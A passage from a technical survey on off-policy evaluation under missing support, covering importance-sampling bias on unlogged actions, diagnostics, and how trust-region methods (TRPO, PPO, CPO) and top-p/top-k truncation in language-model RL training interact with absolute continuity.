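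The log may also contain actions that the target policy never takes. They get weight 0, which wastes data but causes no bias. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support*, illustrate this with samples spread evenly from 0 to 2, a target distribution spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a function that equals 1 on the target's range. The true average is 1. Each sample in the range has weight 2, so the estimate is 1.2 if six of ten samples land there and 0.8 if four do, and these errors average out. Thomas and Brunskill remove much of this noise by discarding the samples outside the range and rescaling by the known probability of landing inside it. In one setting with 50 samples, their method cuts the mean squared error from 6.08 to 0.086.

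### The bias on unlogged actions

If the target policy sometimes takes actions that the logging policy never takes, the same calculation leaves out their share of the value. Sachdeva and colleagues state the result as their first proposition:

E[V̂_IPS] − V(π) = −E_x[sum over a with π₀(a|x) = 0 of π(a|x) q(x, a)].

The bias is minus the expected reward on the unsupported actions. More data does not reduce it, and neither does clipping large weights, which is meant to reduce variance.

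The ratio π/π₀ is infinite at an unsupported action, and *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) describes the weights as infinite when overlap fails. But, as with samples from a model, the log contains no such action, so no infinite weight appears and the estimate looks normal.

In effect, IPS gives every unlogged action a reward of 0. If rewards are clicks or sales, this makes the new policy look worse than it is. If the unlogged actions have negative rewards, IPS leaves those out.

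Suppose the logging policy earns 100 per decision. A new policy earns 110 on average in the 99% of decisions where it takes logged actions. In the other 1%, it takes an action that the logging policy never takes, and loses 1,000,000. Its true value is 0.99 × 110 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,891.1 per decision. IPS gives 108.9 on average because the logs contain no examples of the losing action, so the new policy appears better by 8.9 when it is really worse by 9,991.1.

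This error is more likely because the gaps in logs aren't random. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that logging policies tend to give zero probability to actions with low rewards, to limit the harm of collecting data. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the example of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients. Safety rules like these exclude harmful actions, so treating their reward as 0 greatly overestimates it.

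The bias also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's true value by c, but raises the expected IPS estimate by only c times the new policy's probability of choosing a supported action. In the example, adding 1,000,000 to all rewards, applying IPS and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives −9,891.1 on average, which is the true value. This works because the shifted zero corresponds to the worst possible reward, which the unlogged action happens to earn.

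### Choosing a policy by its IPS score

The error can do more damage when a learner searches a large set of policies for the highest IPS score, since the search favours policies that the log flatters. Sachdeva and colleagues measure the exposure with the support divergence, D(π|π₀), which is the average over contexts of the probability that π gives to unsupported actions. This is the unsupported mass of π relative to π₀. Their first theorem states that, for some rewards between r_min and r_max, the learner can choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

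(r_max − r_min) × (the largest unsupported mass of any policy in the set),

even with infinite data.

They illustrate the theorem with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad policy worth −0.7. Suppose the good policy has full support, while the bad policy puts probability 0.6 on unsupported actions, each of which earns −1. IPS omits the −0.6 that these actions contribute to the bad policy's value, so it estimates that value as −0.1, the same as the good policy's. The learner may then return either policy. If the unsupported probability is above 0.6, the bad policy can score higher.

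The published proof assigns the reward r_min to all logged actions and r_max to all unlogged ones. It works when r_min is at least 0, because then no policy has a higher IPS score than one that takes only logged actions, and the learner can miss the better unlogged actions. When rewards are negative, the proof has to swap the two assignments. If logged actions earn 0 and unlogged ones earn −1, every policy has an IPS score of 0, and the learner may pick the policy that takes unlogged actions most often. The theorem's formula overstates the possible loss when rewards can have either sign. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the learner chooses between the logging policy and a policy that takes only unlogged actions. The second policy has an IPS score of 0 whatever it earns, so the learner can lose at most 1 by choosing wrongly, while the theorem gives 2.

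### The average weight as a diagnostic

In expectation the average weight falls short of 1 by the unsupported mass, as it does for any likelihood ratio. For logged data this is the second theorem of Sachdeva and colleagues:

E[average weight] + D(π|π₀) = 1.

The engineer can easily compute the average weight here, because the target policy is known and the propensities are logged. Checking for a shortfall was of little use with a world model because it required the true probabilities of the world. In the example above, the expected average weight is 0.99, and a log of moderate size would show that the average is below 1 if the weights don't vary too much.

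An unsupported mass of 0.0001 is much harder to detect. Sachdeva and colleagues give a bound that depends on the smallest positive propensity. If that propensity is 0.01, certifying with 95% confidence that the unsupported mass is at most 0.0001 takes more than 7 trillion records. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the most variable weights possible. But even with the modest weights considered earlier, certification takes about a hundred million records.

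The average weight can fall below 1 even when the logging policy has full support. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, measured it on more than 103 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. The logging policy had full support, so the expected average was 1 for every target policy. For a target policy that chooses products uniformly at random, the measured average was 0.982 ± 0.012 on banners with one product and 0.931 ± 0.048 on banners with two. Neither 99% interval contains 1. This is probably because some propensities were tiny. The largest inverse propensity on one-product banners was 536,000. Records with such large weights would pull the average up to 1, but they are so rare that a sample usually contains none.

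Choosing a different target policy can make the test more sensitive. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) uses a policy that chooses uniformly among all actions, and a set of policies that each always pick one action. Suppose the real target policy takes some action 0.01% of the time and the log never contains it. The policy that always picks this action has an average weight of exactly 0, which is easy to notice. This does not help if the logging policy takes the action in most contexts but never in a particular 0.01% of them. The average weight for the policy that always picks the action is then 0.9999 in expectation, so the shortfall is as small as before.

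London and Joachims tested both diagnostics on synthetic logs of 100,000 records with ten actions, removing the rarest action from a fraction of the records. The diagnostics almost always detected the gap until that fraction fell below about 10%, which corresponds to an unsupported mass of 0.01 for the uniform policy.

If the engineer can still run the logging policy, they can check more directly by adding up, for each logged context, the target policy's probabilities for all actions whose propensity is 0. An action with propensity 0 in every context shows up in the first one. A gap confined to 0.01% of contexts has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in about 30,000 contexts, by the formula for rare transitions in the previous section. Recording the whole distribution over actions, not just the chosen action's propensity, makes this check possible later. London and Joachims assume that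 only the chosen action's propensity is available, because a recommender combines many components that are hard to reconstruct.

Even a complete record of propensities can be wrong. A filter that keeps adult content away from minors may reject the logging policy's choice after the system has computed its propensity, so the log records a positive probability for an action that never reaches the user. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) considers another problem, in which engineers estimate propensities from recorded frequencies but something outside the log influenced the choices. The expected average weight is still exactly 1 for every target policy, so checking that average does not reveal that IPS is biased.

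### Restricting actions, filling in rewards, restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare several ways of learning from a log with missing support. One of them, action restriction, sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest. This removes the bias, but the learned policy can never take an action outside the log, and the system has to consult the old logging policy at every decision.

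Reward extrapolation keeps all the actions and fills in a guess for each unlogged reward. The guess can be the lowest possible reward (called conservative extrapolation) or the prediction of a regression model trained on the log.

Policy restriction allows only policies whose unsupported mass is below some limit κ, and uses the average weight to estimate that mass. In practice the learner adds a constant k to every reward and maximises the IPS score. In expectation this changes the score to

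k + E[V̂_IPS] − k D(π|π₀),

so k acts as a price on unsupported mass. Plain IPS has k = 0. Setting k to −r_min gives conservative extrapolation, again in expectation. Policy restriction treats k as a free choice between these values or beyond them.

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The context was an image, the action was a guess at its class, and the reward was 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The logging policy came from a neural network trained for only two passes through the data, which was right 57% of the time. The researchers set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, then made the policy more and more decisive so that more actions fell below the threshold. The other experiment used records of credit-card transactions with 28 features each. Twenty features served as the context, and the remaining eight, after rescaling, served as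 the rewards of eight actions.

Plain IPS got worse on both datasets as support shrank. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is identical to conservative extrapolation, since the lowest reward is 0. Shifting the rewards to between −1 and 0 sharply reduced its performance. The same guesses are still right, but a correct guess now earns 0 and a wrong one −1, so IPS scores every unlogged guess as if it were correct. Policy restriction still did well after the shift.

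Action restriction also did poorly, although it has no bias. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it often removes the best action. Regression extrapolation tended to beat conservative extrapolation. Policy restriction and doubly robust estimation, which also uses a regression model, were the methods that worked well on both datasets. Sachdeva and colleagues then weakened the regression model by hiding some of its input features. Every method that relied on the model became substantially less accurate, while policy restriction, which doesn't use one, was unaffected.

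Choosing k still requires a guess about the rewards of unlogged actions. One way to estimate them is to use a policy that favours the least likely logged actions in each context, on the assumption that rarely logged actions resemble unlogged ones. With k chosen this way, policy restriction reached 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 43% of the actions unsupported, and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. Choosing k by conservative extrapolation instead gave 83.5% accuracy with 81% unsupported.

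These results come from a kind of gap that is easier to handle. A guess missing for one picture of a cat is probably in the log for other pictures of cats, and a neural network can generalise between them. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes actions missing in certain contexts from new actions, which are missing in all of them, and concludes that existing methods for the first kind cannot handle the second. The missing action in the example above is of the harder kind, since the log has no reward for it in any context.

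### What doubly robust estimation does with unlogged actions

The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from a reward model q̂(x, a) and corrects it with the logged rewards:

V̂_DR = (1/n) × sum over i of {[sum over a of π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i, a)] + w_i [r_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)]},

where w_i is the IPS weight. The first part is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second is the weighted prediction error on the logged action. Under full support this correction cancels the model's error on average, so the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model are correct, hence the name.

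An unlogged action has no record and therefore no correction. Its prediction goes into the estimate unchanged, and the bias is

E_x[sum over a with π₀(a|x) = 0 of π(a|x) (q̂(x, a) − q(x, a))].

The propensities of 0 here are accurate, but they don't protect against bias. If the reward model predicts 0 for every unlogged action, the bias is the same as in IPS.

The table shows the average estimate from several methods for the policy whose true value is −9,891.1. Self-normalised IPS divides the IPS estimate by the average weight, and its figure is the limit for large samples.

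| Method | Reward implicitly given to the unlogged action | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0 | 108.9 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 110, the average over the logged actions | 110 |
| DR with a model that predicts 100 | 100 | 109.9 |
| Conservative, lowest reward set at −50 | −50 | 108.4 |
| Conservative, lowest reward set at −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −9,891.1 |

The engineer gets the right answer only because they already know how bad the action could be. Someone who assumed it could be no worse than the lowest reward in the log might use −50 and would still approve the policy.

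London and Joachims, in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms* (2020), bound the reward model's error on new actions using tools from domain adaptation, the theory of training on one distribution and predicting on another. One term in their bound measures how differently predictors can behave on the logging and target distributions, and an engineer can estimate it without rewards. Another is the smallest combined error that any predictor in the chosen class could achieve on the two distributions. This term is zero if the class contains the true reward function, but checking that would require rewards for the new actions.

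Confidence intervals do not reveal the problem, because the usual standard errors measure only how much the estimate varies between samples. Tamano simulated logs of 1,000 records with five actions, varying the share of contexts in which the logging policy always took the same action. As this share rose, 95% intervals from IPS, DR and the reward model alone contained the true value less often.

### Borrowing rewards from other contexts and other places

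Several newer methods estimate the missing rewards from other parts of the data. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) groups similar contexts and, when an action is scarce in one context, uses rewards from the others in its group.

Tamano conditions the importance weights on an earlier context instead of the present one. A hospital might never give a certain drug at a patient's present blood pressure. But among patients whose reading four hours ago matched this patient's, some now have a different blood pressure and receive the drug. Given only the earlier reading, the drug has a positive probability, so the weight is finite. The resulting estimator is unbiased if the reward model's error does not depend on the present context once the earlier context and the action are fixed. Only part of that condition can be checked against the log, because it also covers combinations of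 context and action that the log lacks.

In Tamano's simulations, which are designed to have support at the earlier time, the method stays almost unbiased and its intervals have close to 95% coverage. A test on 16,043 intensive-care stays is much less informative, because IPS, DR, the reward model and the new method all estimate the value of a policy for giving blood-pressure drugs as 0.953 or 0.954, and the true value is unknown.

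Data from other hospitals or countries can cover actions that are new in one place. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, group similar places and require only that every action the target policy might take is also taken by the logging policy somewhere in the group. They split the expected reward into an effect shared across the group and an effect specific to each place. They estimate the shared effect by applying IPS-style weights to the pooled data, and the local effect with a reward model. The bias is zero if the model's error in the target hospital equals a weighted average of its errors across the group. This condition can't be checked from the target hospital's own records for a treatment it has never given.

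### Deterministic logging

Many systems always choose the same action in the same context. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out that the highest bidder in an online ad auction wins with probability one, so every other ad has probability zero. The logs then lack full support for any target policy that would ever choose a different action.

When the logging policy is deterministic, every logged action has propensity 1, so its weight is π(a|x), which never exceeds 1. Missing support therefore doesn't produce large weights. The average weight is the share of decisions on which the two policies agree, and the rest is unsupported mass.

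*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items and so six possible rankings. The logging policy always shows the same ranking, which the new policy chooses 10% of the time. That ranking has a weight of 0.1, and the paper lists the other five weights as "NA". Every record has the same weight, so the weights have zero variance, even though the unsupported mass is 0.9.

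Their method uses the randomness in users' clicks. A user who sees a fixed ranking may click any item in it, so the method replaces the ratio of ranking probabilities with the ratio of the probabilities of a click on a given item under each policy. In the example these ratios are 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4, all finite. The estimator is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy also has some chance of a click under the old one, and if the reward after a click depends only on the user and the item. An item that the old system never displayed has no chance of a click, so the method cannot help with it. A model also has to predict the click probabilities under the new policy, because they involve rankings that the user never saw.

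*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the boundaries where a deterministic rule switches from one action to another. Suppose a shop sends a coupon to every customer with a score above 0.7. Customers at 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly alike, but only one group gets the coupon, so comparing them gives the coupon's effect near the threshold. Evaluating an arbitrary policy this way requires assuming that the difference in reward between two actions is the same in every context. If the difference varies, the comparison is valid only near the boundary, which may be enough for a policy that moves the threshold slightly. Narita and colleagues applied the method to a coupon rule at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost.

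### Reporting a range, or trying the action

An engineer who trusts none of these assumptions can report a range. Khan and colleagues split the value into a part that the log determines and a part that it does not, then take the best and worst cases for the second part. In the example, the log determines 108.9. If rewards lie between −1,000,000 and 200, the missing 1% adds between −10,000 and 2, so the value lies between −9,891.1 and 110.9. This approach goes back to a 1990 paper by Charles Manski.

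To narrow the range, Khan and colleagues assume that an action's expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts. In a context where the action was never logged, its expected reward is then at least its expected reward in any logged context minus L times the distance between the two. They prove that, as the data grow, their range becomes as narrow as this assumption allows. L has to be chosen from knowledge of the field. If an action was never logged in any context, there is no context to measure distance from, so the range again depends only on the limits on rewards.

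The alternative is to collect the missing rewards. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) notes that offline data generally cannot remove the bias when the gap in support is large, and proposes live trials of only the actions that the log covers poorly. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) designs the logging probabilities in advance so that support is guaranteed. Both approaches require someone to take the action. In the example, a single trial costs 1,000,000, which equals the expected loss from that action over 100 decisions if the company deploys the new policy based on the IPS estimate.

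## Trust-region policy updates and truncated sampling in language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a learner runs its current policy, uses the rewards to compute an improved one, and usually has to judge the improved policy on data from the old one. The old policy is the logging policy and the new one is the target policy. Trust-region methods keep the two close so that the old data remain informative. The best-known method is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). TRPO has a lower bound on the new policy's performance, and only part of that bound requires the new policy to be absolutely continuous with respect to the old one.

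### The policy-improvement bound

Let J(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from the start. It equals the reward plus γ times the old policy's value at the next state, minus the old policy's value at s. When these terms are added up along a run, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

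J(new) = J(old) + E_new[sum over t of γ^t A(s_t, a_t)].

The identity is exact and contains no likelihood ratio. It is hard to use because the states come from the new policy, which nobody has run yet. TRPO replaces them with states from the old policy, while the actions still come from the new one. The result is the surrogate objective:

L(new) = J(old) + E_old[sum over t of γ^t Ā(s_t)], where Ā(s) = sum over a of π_new(a|s) A(s, a).

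We can bound the surrogate's error with a coupling, as in the simulation lemma. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in any state, and ε the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. We can draw the two policies' actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most α in each state.

The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so Ā(s) can differ from zero only through actions on which the policies disagree. Its size is therefore at most 2αε. If the policies have agreed on every action before step t, they are in the same state at step t and the surrogate makes no error there. They have disagreed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, and then the two values of Ā differ by at most 4αε. Adding up 4αε(1 − (1 − α)^t) over all steps, with discounting, gives

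J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

The penalty contains α² because an error requires two disagreements, one to separate the runs and a later one to make Ā nonzero. The proof never divides by the old policy's probabilities, so the bound holds even if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took.

### Where the samples come in

Computing Ā(s) exactly requires the advantage of every action. With few actions and a simulator that can return to any state, one can try each action in turn, and Schulman and colleagues describe this option. Otherwise they sample actions from some distribution q and reweight them:

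Ā(s) = E_q[(π_new(a|s)/q(a|s)) A(s, a)].

This step needs absolute continuity. In the simplest version of TRPO, q is the old policy, so the average leaves out every action that only the new policy takes. Schulman and colleagues require the support of q to include the old policy's support. That is enough at the start of an update, when the two policies are equal, but once they differ, the support of q must also include the new policy's support.

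In a process with one state and a discount factor of 0.99, the old policy always takes an action with reward 0 and never takes a second action with reward −1,000,000. The new policy takes the second action with probability 0.001, so its expected reward is −1,000 per step and its value is −100,000. The exact surrogate is also −100,000, and subtracting the penalty of 39,600 gives a correct lower bound of −139,600. The sampled surrogate is 0 because it includes only the first action, whose advantage is 0. Subtracting the same penalty gives −39,600, which is higher than the new policy's actual value and therefore not a valid lower bound.

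The missing part of the surrogate is proportional to the unsupported mass, while the penalty is proportional to α², so for small updates the penalty is too small to make up for the missing part. The penalty also contains ε, which is 1,000,000 here only because of the untried action. An engineer who estimates ε from the data gets 0, which appears to guarantee that the new policy loses nothing.

TRPO replaces the advantage with the Q-value, the total expected reward after taking an action, because this changes the objective only by a constant. That is true if the ratios average to 1, which requires absolute continuity. Suppose the ordinary action has a Q-value of −100. Moving 1% of the probability onto an untried action changes the sampled average from −100 to −99, so the update looks like an improvement whatever the untried action does. Inverse propensity scoring depends on the zero of the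 reward scale in the same way.

These problems did not arise in the original experiments because Schulman and colleagues used normal distributions for simulated robots and softmax outputs for Atari games, both of which give every action positive probability. For the games, they also found that a uniform q worked well. It covers every policy, but only because the learner tries untested actions in a simulator.

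### The direction of the KL divergence

TRPO replaces α² in the bound with the largest KL divergence in any state, since squared total variation is at most KL. Both the bound and the constraint in the original paper use KL(old‖new). This divergence is infinite when the new policy drops an action that the old policy could take, although the likelihood ratio for that action is just zero. Adding an action that the old policy ruled out leaves the divergence finite, even though the ratio then has a zero denominator.

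If the old policy is (1, 0) and the new policy is (0.99, 0.01), KL(old‖new) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, while KL(new‖old) is infinite. In general, if the new policy gives a total probability of u in some state to actions that the old policy never takes there, KL(old‖new) in that state is at least −ln(1 − u). Limiting this divergence to δ therefore limits u to 1 − e^(−δ). The TRPO experiments used δ = 0.01, which allows u to be as large as 0.00995.

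The practical algorithm constrains the average divergence over visited states, so the limit is looser in individual states. If the policy changes in only 1% of visited states, the divergence in each changed state can be 1, and the new policy can then put 63% of its probability there on untried actions.

In the bound, KL(old‖new) has one advantage over total variation. It is at least the unsupported mass u, so the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to u. If ε is correct and the discount factor is at least 1/3, the penalty covers whatever the sampled surrogate leaves out. In the example with probability 0.001, the bound is true, but the KL penalty is about 39.6 million, roughly 400 times the real loss. Schulman and colleagues drop this penalty in practice because it would make the updates tiny. They use the constraint with radius δ instead, which does not make up for the missing actions.

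Later papers differ in which policy they put first in the KL divergence. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) keeps the old policy first, while *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the new one first. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) switches to KL(new‖old) and says that the guarantee is no weaker. This is correct for the bound, since Pinsker's inequality holds for either order, but the two constraints allow different policies. With the new policy first, no finite radius allows the new policy to add an action that the old one ruled out in any state included in the average.

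TRPO chooses its step using a quadratic approximation that is the same for both directions of the KL divergence, because their second derivatives are equal where the policies are equal. The approximation is also inaccurate for rare actions. Suppose there are two actions, and a change in one's softmax score raises its probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.01. The approximation gives a divergence of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, but the actual divergence is 0.01 nats with the old policy first and 0.22 nats with the new one first. After choosing a step, TRPO checks the actual divergence and shortens the step if the divergence is too large, so the order of the policies matters in that check.

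### Bounds on safety costs

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) extends the method to problems with a limit on some cost, such as the time a robot spends in an unsafe area. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bound the new policy's cost from above:

J_C(new) − J_C(old) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × E[A_C(s, a) + (2γε_C/(1 − γ)) TV(s)].

Here A_C is the advantage computed for costs, ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average of A_C under the new policy, and TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s. The states come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. Like the TRPO bound, this form doesn't require absolute continuity. The paper's main theorem does, because it writes the same quantity with the ratio π_new/π_old, which its proof introduces using the importance-sampling identity.

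CPO maximises the reward surrogate while keeping the estimated cost below its limit and the average KL(new‖old) below δ. Achiam and colleagues attribute this order of arguments to TRPO as well, although the TRPO paper uses KL(old‖new). The order determines whether the trust region excludes an action that the cost estimate misses.

Suppose the costly action in the one-state process has a cost of 1,000,000, the limit on total cost is 10, and δ is 0.01. The new policy takes this action with probability 0.0099, so its total expected cost is 990,000.

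| How the learner computes the expected cost | Trust region on KL(new‖old) | Trust region on KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, over all actions | Both constraints reject the policy | The cost constraint rejects it |
| From samples of the old policy | The trust region rejects it | Neither constraint rejects it |

If the learner estimates the cost from samples and computes the divergence with the old policy first, it gets a cost of 0 and a divergence of 0.00995, so it accepts a policy whose cost is 99,000 times the limit. Putting the new policy first makes the divergence infinite, which prevents this, but only if the learner computes the divergence over all actions and has visited the state in question.

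Even without support mismatch, the cost guarantee is weak. Achiam and colleagues prove that one update can exceed the cost limit by at most √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)². Their experiments use a δ of 0.01 and a γ of 0.995, which makes this bound about 5,600 times ε_C. A cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of only 200, so the guarantee is vacuous unless ε_C is below about 0.036.

In simulation, CPO did much better than this guarantee, keeping three kinds of robot close to their cost limits, while TRPO, which does not account for costs, exceeded them. These robots also used normal distributions over actions, so the results don't show what happens when an action has probability zero. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin using a learned model that predicts whether the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. Like a world model, this model can miss a failure that is absent from its data.

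### Total variation from sampled ratios

Most current language-model training measures the change in the policy from the ratios of sampled actions. Write r(a) = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, use the identity

TV = ½ E_old|r − 1|,

which holds if the new policy is absolutely continuous with respect to the old one. The proof takes one line. Total variation is half the sum of |π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)|, and wherever π_old is positive, each term equals π_old(a|s) |r(a) − 1|.

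Actions with π_old = 0 contribute π_new(a|s) to the sum, and no ratio accounts for them. If u is their total probability under the new policy, the general formula is

TV = ½ E_old|r − 1| + u/2.

For the policies (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01), the only ratio is 0.99. The sampled term and the correction are each 0.005, which add up to the true value of 0.01.

The sampled term is at least half the total variation. The ratios average 1 − u under the old policy, so the average of |r − 1| is at least u and the correction is never larger than the sampled term. A one-sided version needs no correction. Total variation also equals the sum of π_old − π_new over the actions whose probability fell, and all of those actions have positive probability under the old policy. Hence TV = E_old[max(1 − r, 0)], even without absolute continuity.

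A limit on the ratios therefore still bounds total variation, though less tightly. Yang and colleagues prove that if |r − 1| is at most ε for every action the old policy can take, and absolute continuity holds, then total variation is at most ε/2. Without absolute continuity, both total variation and the unsupported mass can be as large as ε. With ε = 0.2, a fifth of the new policy's actions could be ones the old policy never takes.

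### PPO's clipping and unsampled actions

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and others published in 2017, replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule. For each sampled action, it maximises the smaller of r A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A, where clip moves r to the nearest end of the interval if r lies outside it, and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage A is positive and the ratio r is already above 1.2, raising r further does not increase the objective, so the action's gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero if A is negative and r is below 0.8.

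Clipping removes the incentive to move a sampled ratio further outside the interval, but updates for other samples can still move it there. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region. Clipping also applies only to actions in the batch. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes |r − 1|/2 as a single-sample estimate of total variation, but an action with π_old = 0 is never sampled. If the old policy is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.81, 0.19), every sampled ratio is 0.81 and clipping never takes effect.

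Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the score of a sampled action moves probability to all the others, including unsampled ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when a gradient step penalises a sampled action, the scores of all other actions rise in proportion to their own current probabilities.

Suppose four actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and the old policy never samples the last two. A step of size 1 against the first action raises the total probability of the last two from 0.10 to 0.115, and a step of the same size in favour of the first action lowers that total from 0.10 to 0.078. The learner had no evidence about the last two actions in either case.

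DPPO, a method from Qi and colleagues, compares the two policies' whole distributions instead of a single ratio, so its test also depends on actions that weren't sampled. The engine that generates text usually reports only the most probable options, so DPPO groups the rest into one category. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler variant that checks only how far the sampled action's probability has moved, so it ignores unsampled actions, as PPO does. They compared it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, on 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. When the learner sent new weights to the text generator after every update, the variant scored 33.96% and GRPO scored 31.25%. When the learner sent them only every eight updates, the variant scored 32.71% and GRPO scored 30.17%. Each figure comes from a single training run with full support,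 so the comparison doesn't test unsupported actions or DPPO's whole-distribution test.

### Top-p and top-k sampling

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. In exact arithmetic, the model's softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability, so two such models are absolutely continuous with respect to each other.

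The sampler often rules out some tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. A sampling temperature above 0 changes the probabilities but leaves them all positive.

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and the sampler uses top-p with p = 0.9. The sampler keeps the first two tokens and samples them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. If training evaluates the untruncated model, the ratios for the kept tokens are 0.6/(2/3) and 0.3/(1/3), both equal to 0.9. The sampled formula gives a total variation of 0.05. The true value is 0.10, because the two dropped tokens add half their combined probability of 0.10, and the formula misses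 them.

This mismatch exists before any update, when both distributions come from the same weights. The ratios for kept tokens also start below 1, the center of PPO's interval, so a kept token's probability can rise by 33% before its ratio reaches 1.2 but fall by only 11% before it reaches 0.8.

As in the two-outcome world, KL(new‖old) is infinite but its sampled estimate is finite. Averaging r ln r gives −0.095. A common variant adds 1 − r to each term so that the estimate can't be negative, and it gives 0.005. From these estimates, the policy would appear to have hardly changed.

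In many training systems, even the ratio of 0.9 doesn't appear. These systems generate responses with an inference engine, which is software built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Yang and colleagues note that a standard choice is to recompute the old probabilities in the training engine. If that engine doesn't apply the truncation, the recomputed probabilities of the kept tokens are 0.6 and 0.3, the same as the new ones. Every ratio is then exactly 1 and the measured total variation is 0, although the samples still come from the truncated distribution. Using the sampler's actual probabilities would give an average weight of 0.9, which the average-weight check for logged data treats as a sign of missing support.

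The two engines also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding. This usually makes the ratio noisy rather than zero or undefined, but some calculations fail. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the mismatch in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the 16-bit format bf16, a probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so computing the log-odds requires dividing by zero. They instead compute the ratio from the difference of two log-probabilities, which remains finite.

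### Long responses

Token ratios multiply over a response, as step ratios do over a world model's rollout. If every position resembles the example, the ratio is 0.35 after 10 tokens, 0.000027 after 100 and about 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. The last figure rounds to exactly 0 in single precision. The unsupported mass is 1 minus the ratio, so for long responses the untruncated model puts almost all its probability on responses the sampler can't produce.

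Real models are often nearly certain of the next token, and top-p then removes much less than 10% of the probability. The effect still compounds over a long response. If truncation removes 0.1% of the probability at each token, a response of 10,000 tokens has a ratio of about 0.000045.

PPO and GRPO, two common training methods, weight each token separately instead of using this product. Yu and colleagues point out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. Other methods use the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 0.9 in the example regardless of length.

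A geometric mean can also hide large changes. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tokens with ratios of 10 and 0.1, whose geometric mean is 1. Truncation lowers the ratio of every kept token, so it can cancel the effect of an update that raised the same tokens' probabilities. *CARM* instead averages the absolute values of the log-ratios. This prevents cancellation, but the average still covers only sampled tokens.

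Truncation has different effects on two theoretical guarantees for responses. Yang and colleagues consider responses of T tokens with a reward between −ξ and ξ, and assume absolute continuity at every state that the old policy reaches. Their surrogate is the old policy's average of the reward times the sum of r − 1 over the tokens. They then give two lower bounds on the change in expected reward. Let D be the expected sum of total variation over the response, and let α again be its largest value in any state. The bounds are

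surrogate − 4ξD and surrogate − 2ξT(T − 1)α².

The bound with D doesn't require absolute continuity. Expected reward can't fall by more than 2ξD, and the surrogate can't exceed 2ξD, so the inequality holds for any two policies as long as D is the true total variation between them. The limit on the surrogate also means that the bound's right-hand side is at most −2ξD. This is negative whenever the policies differ, so the bound can never guarantee an improvement.

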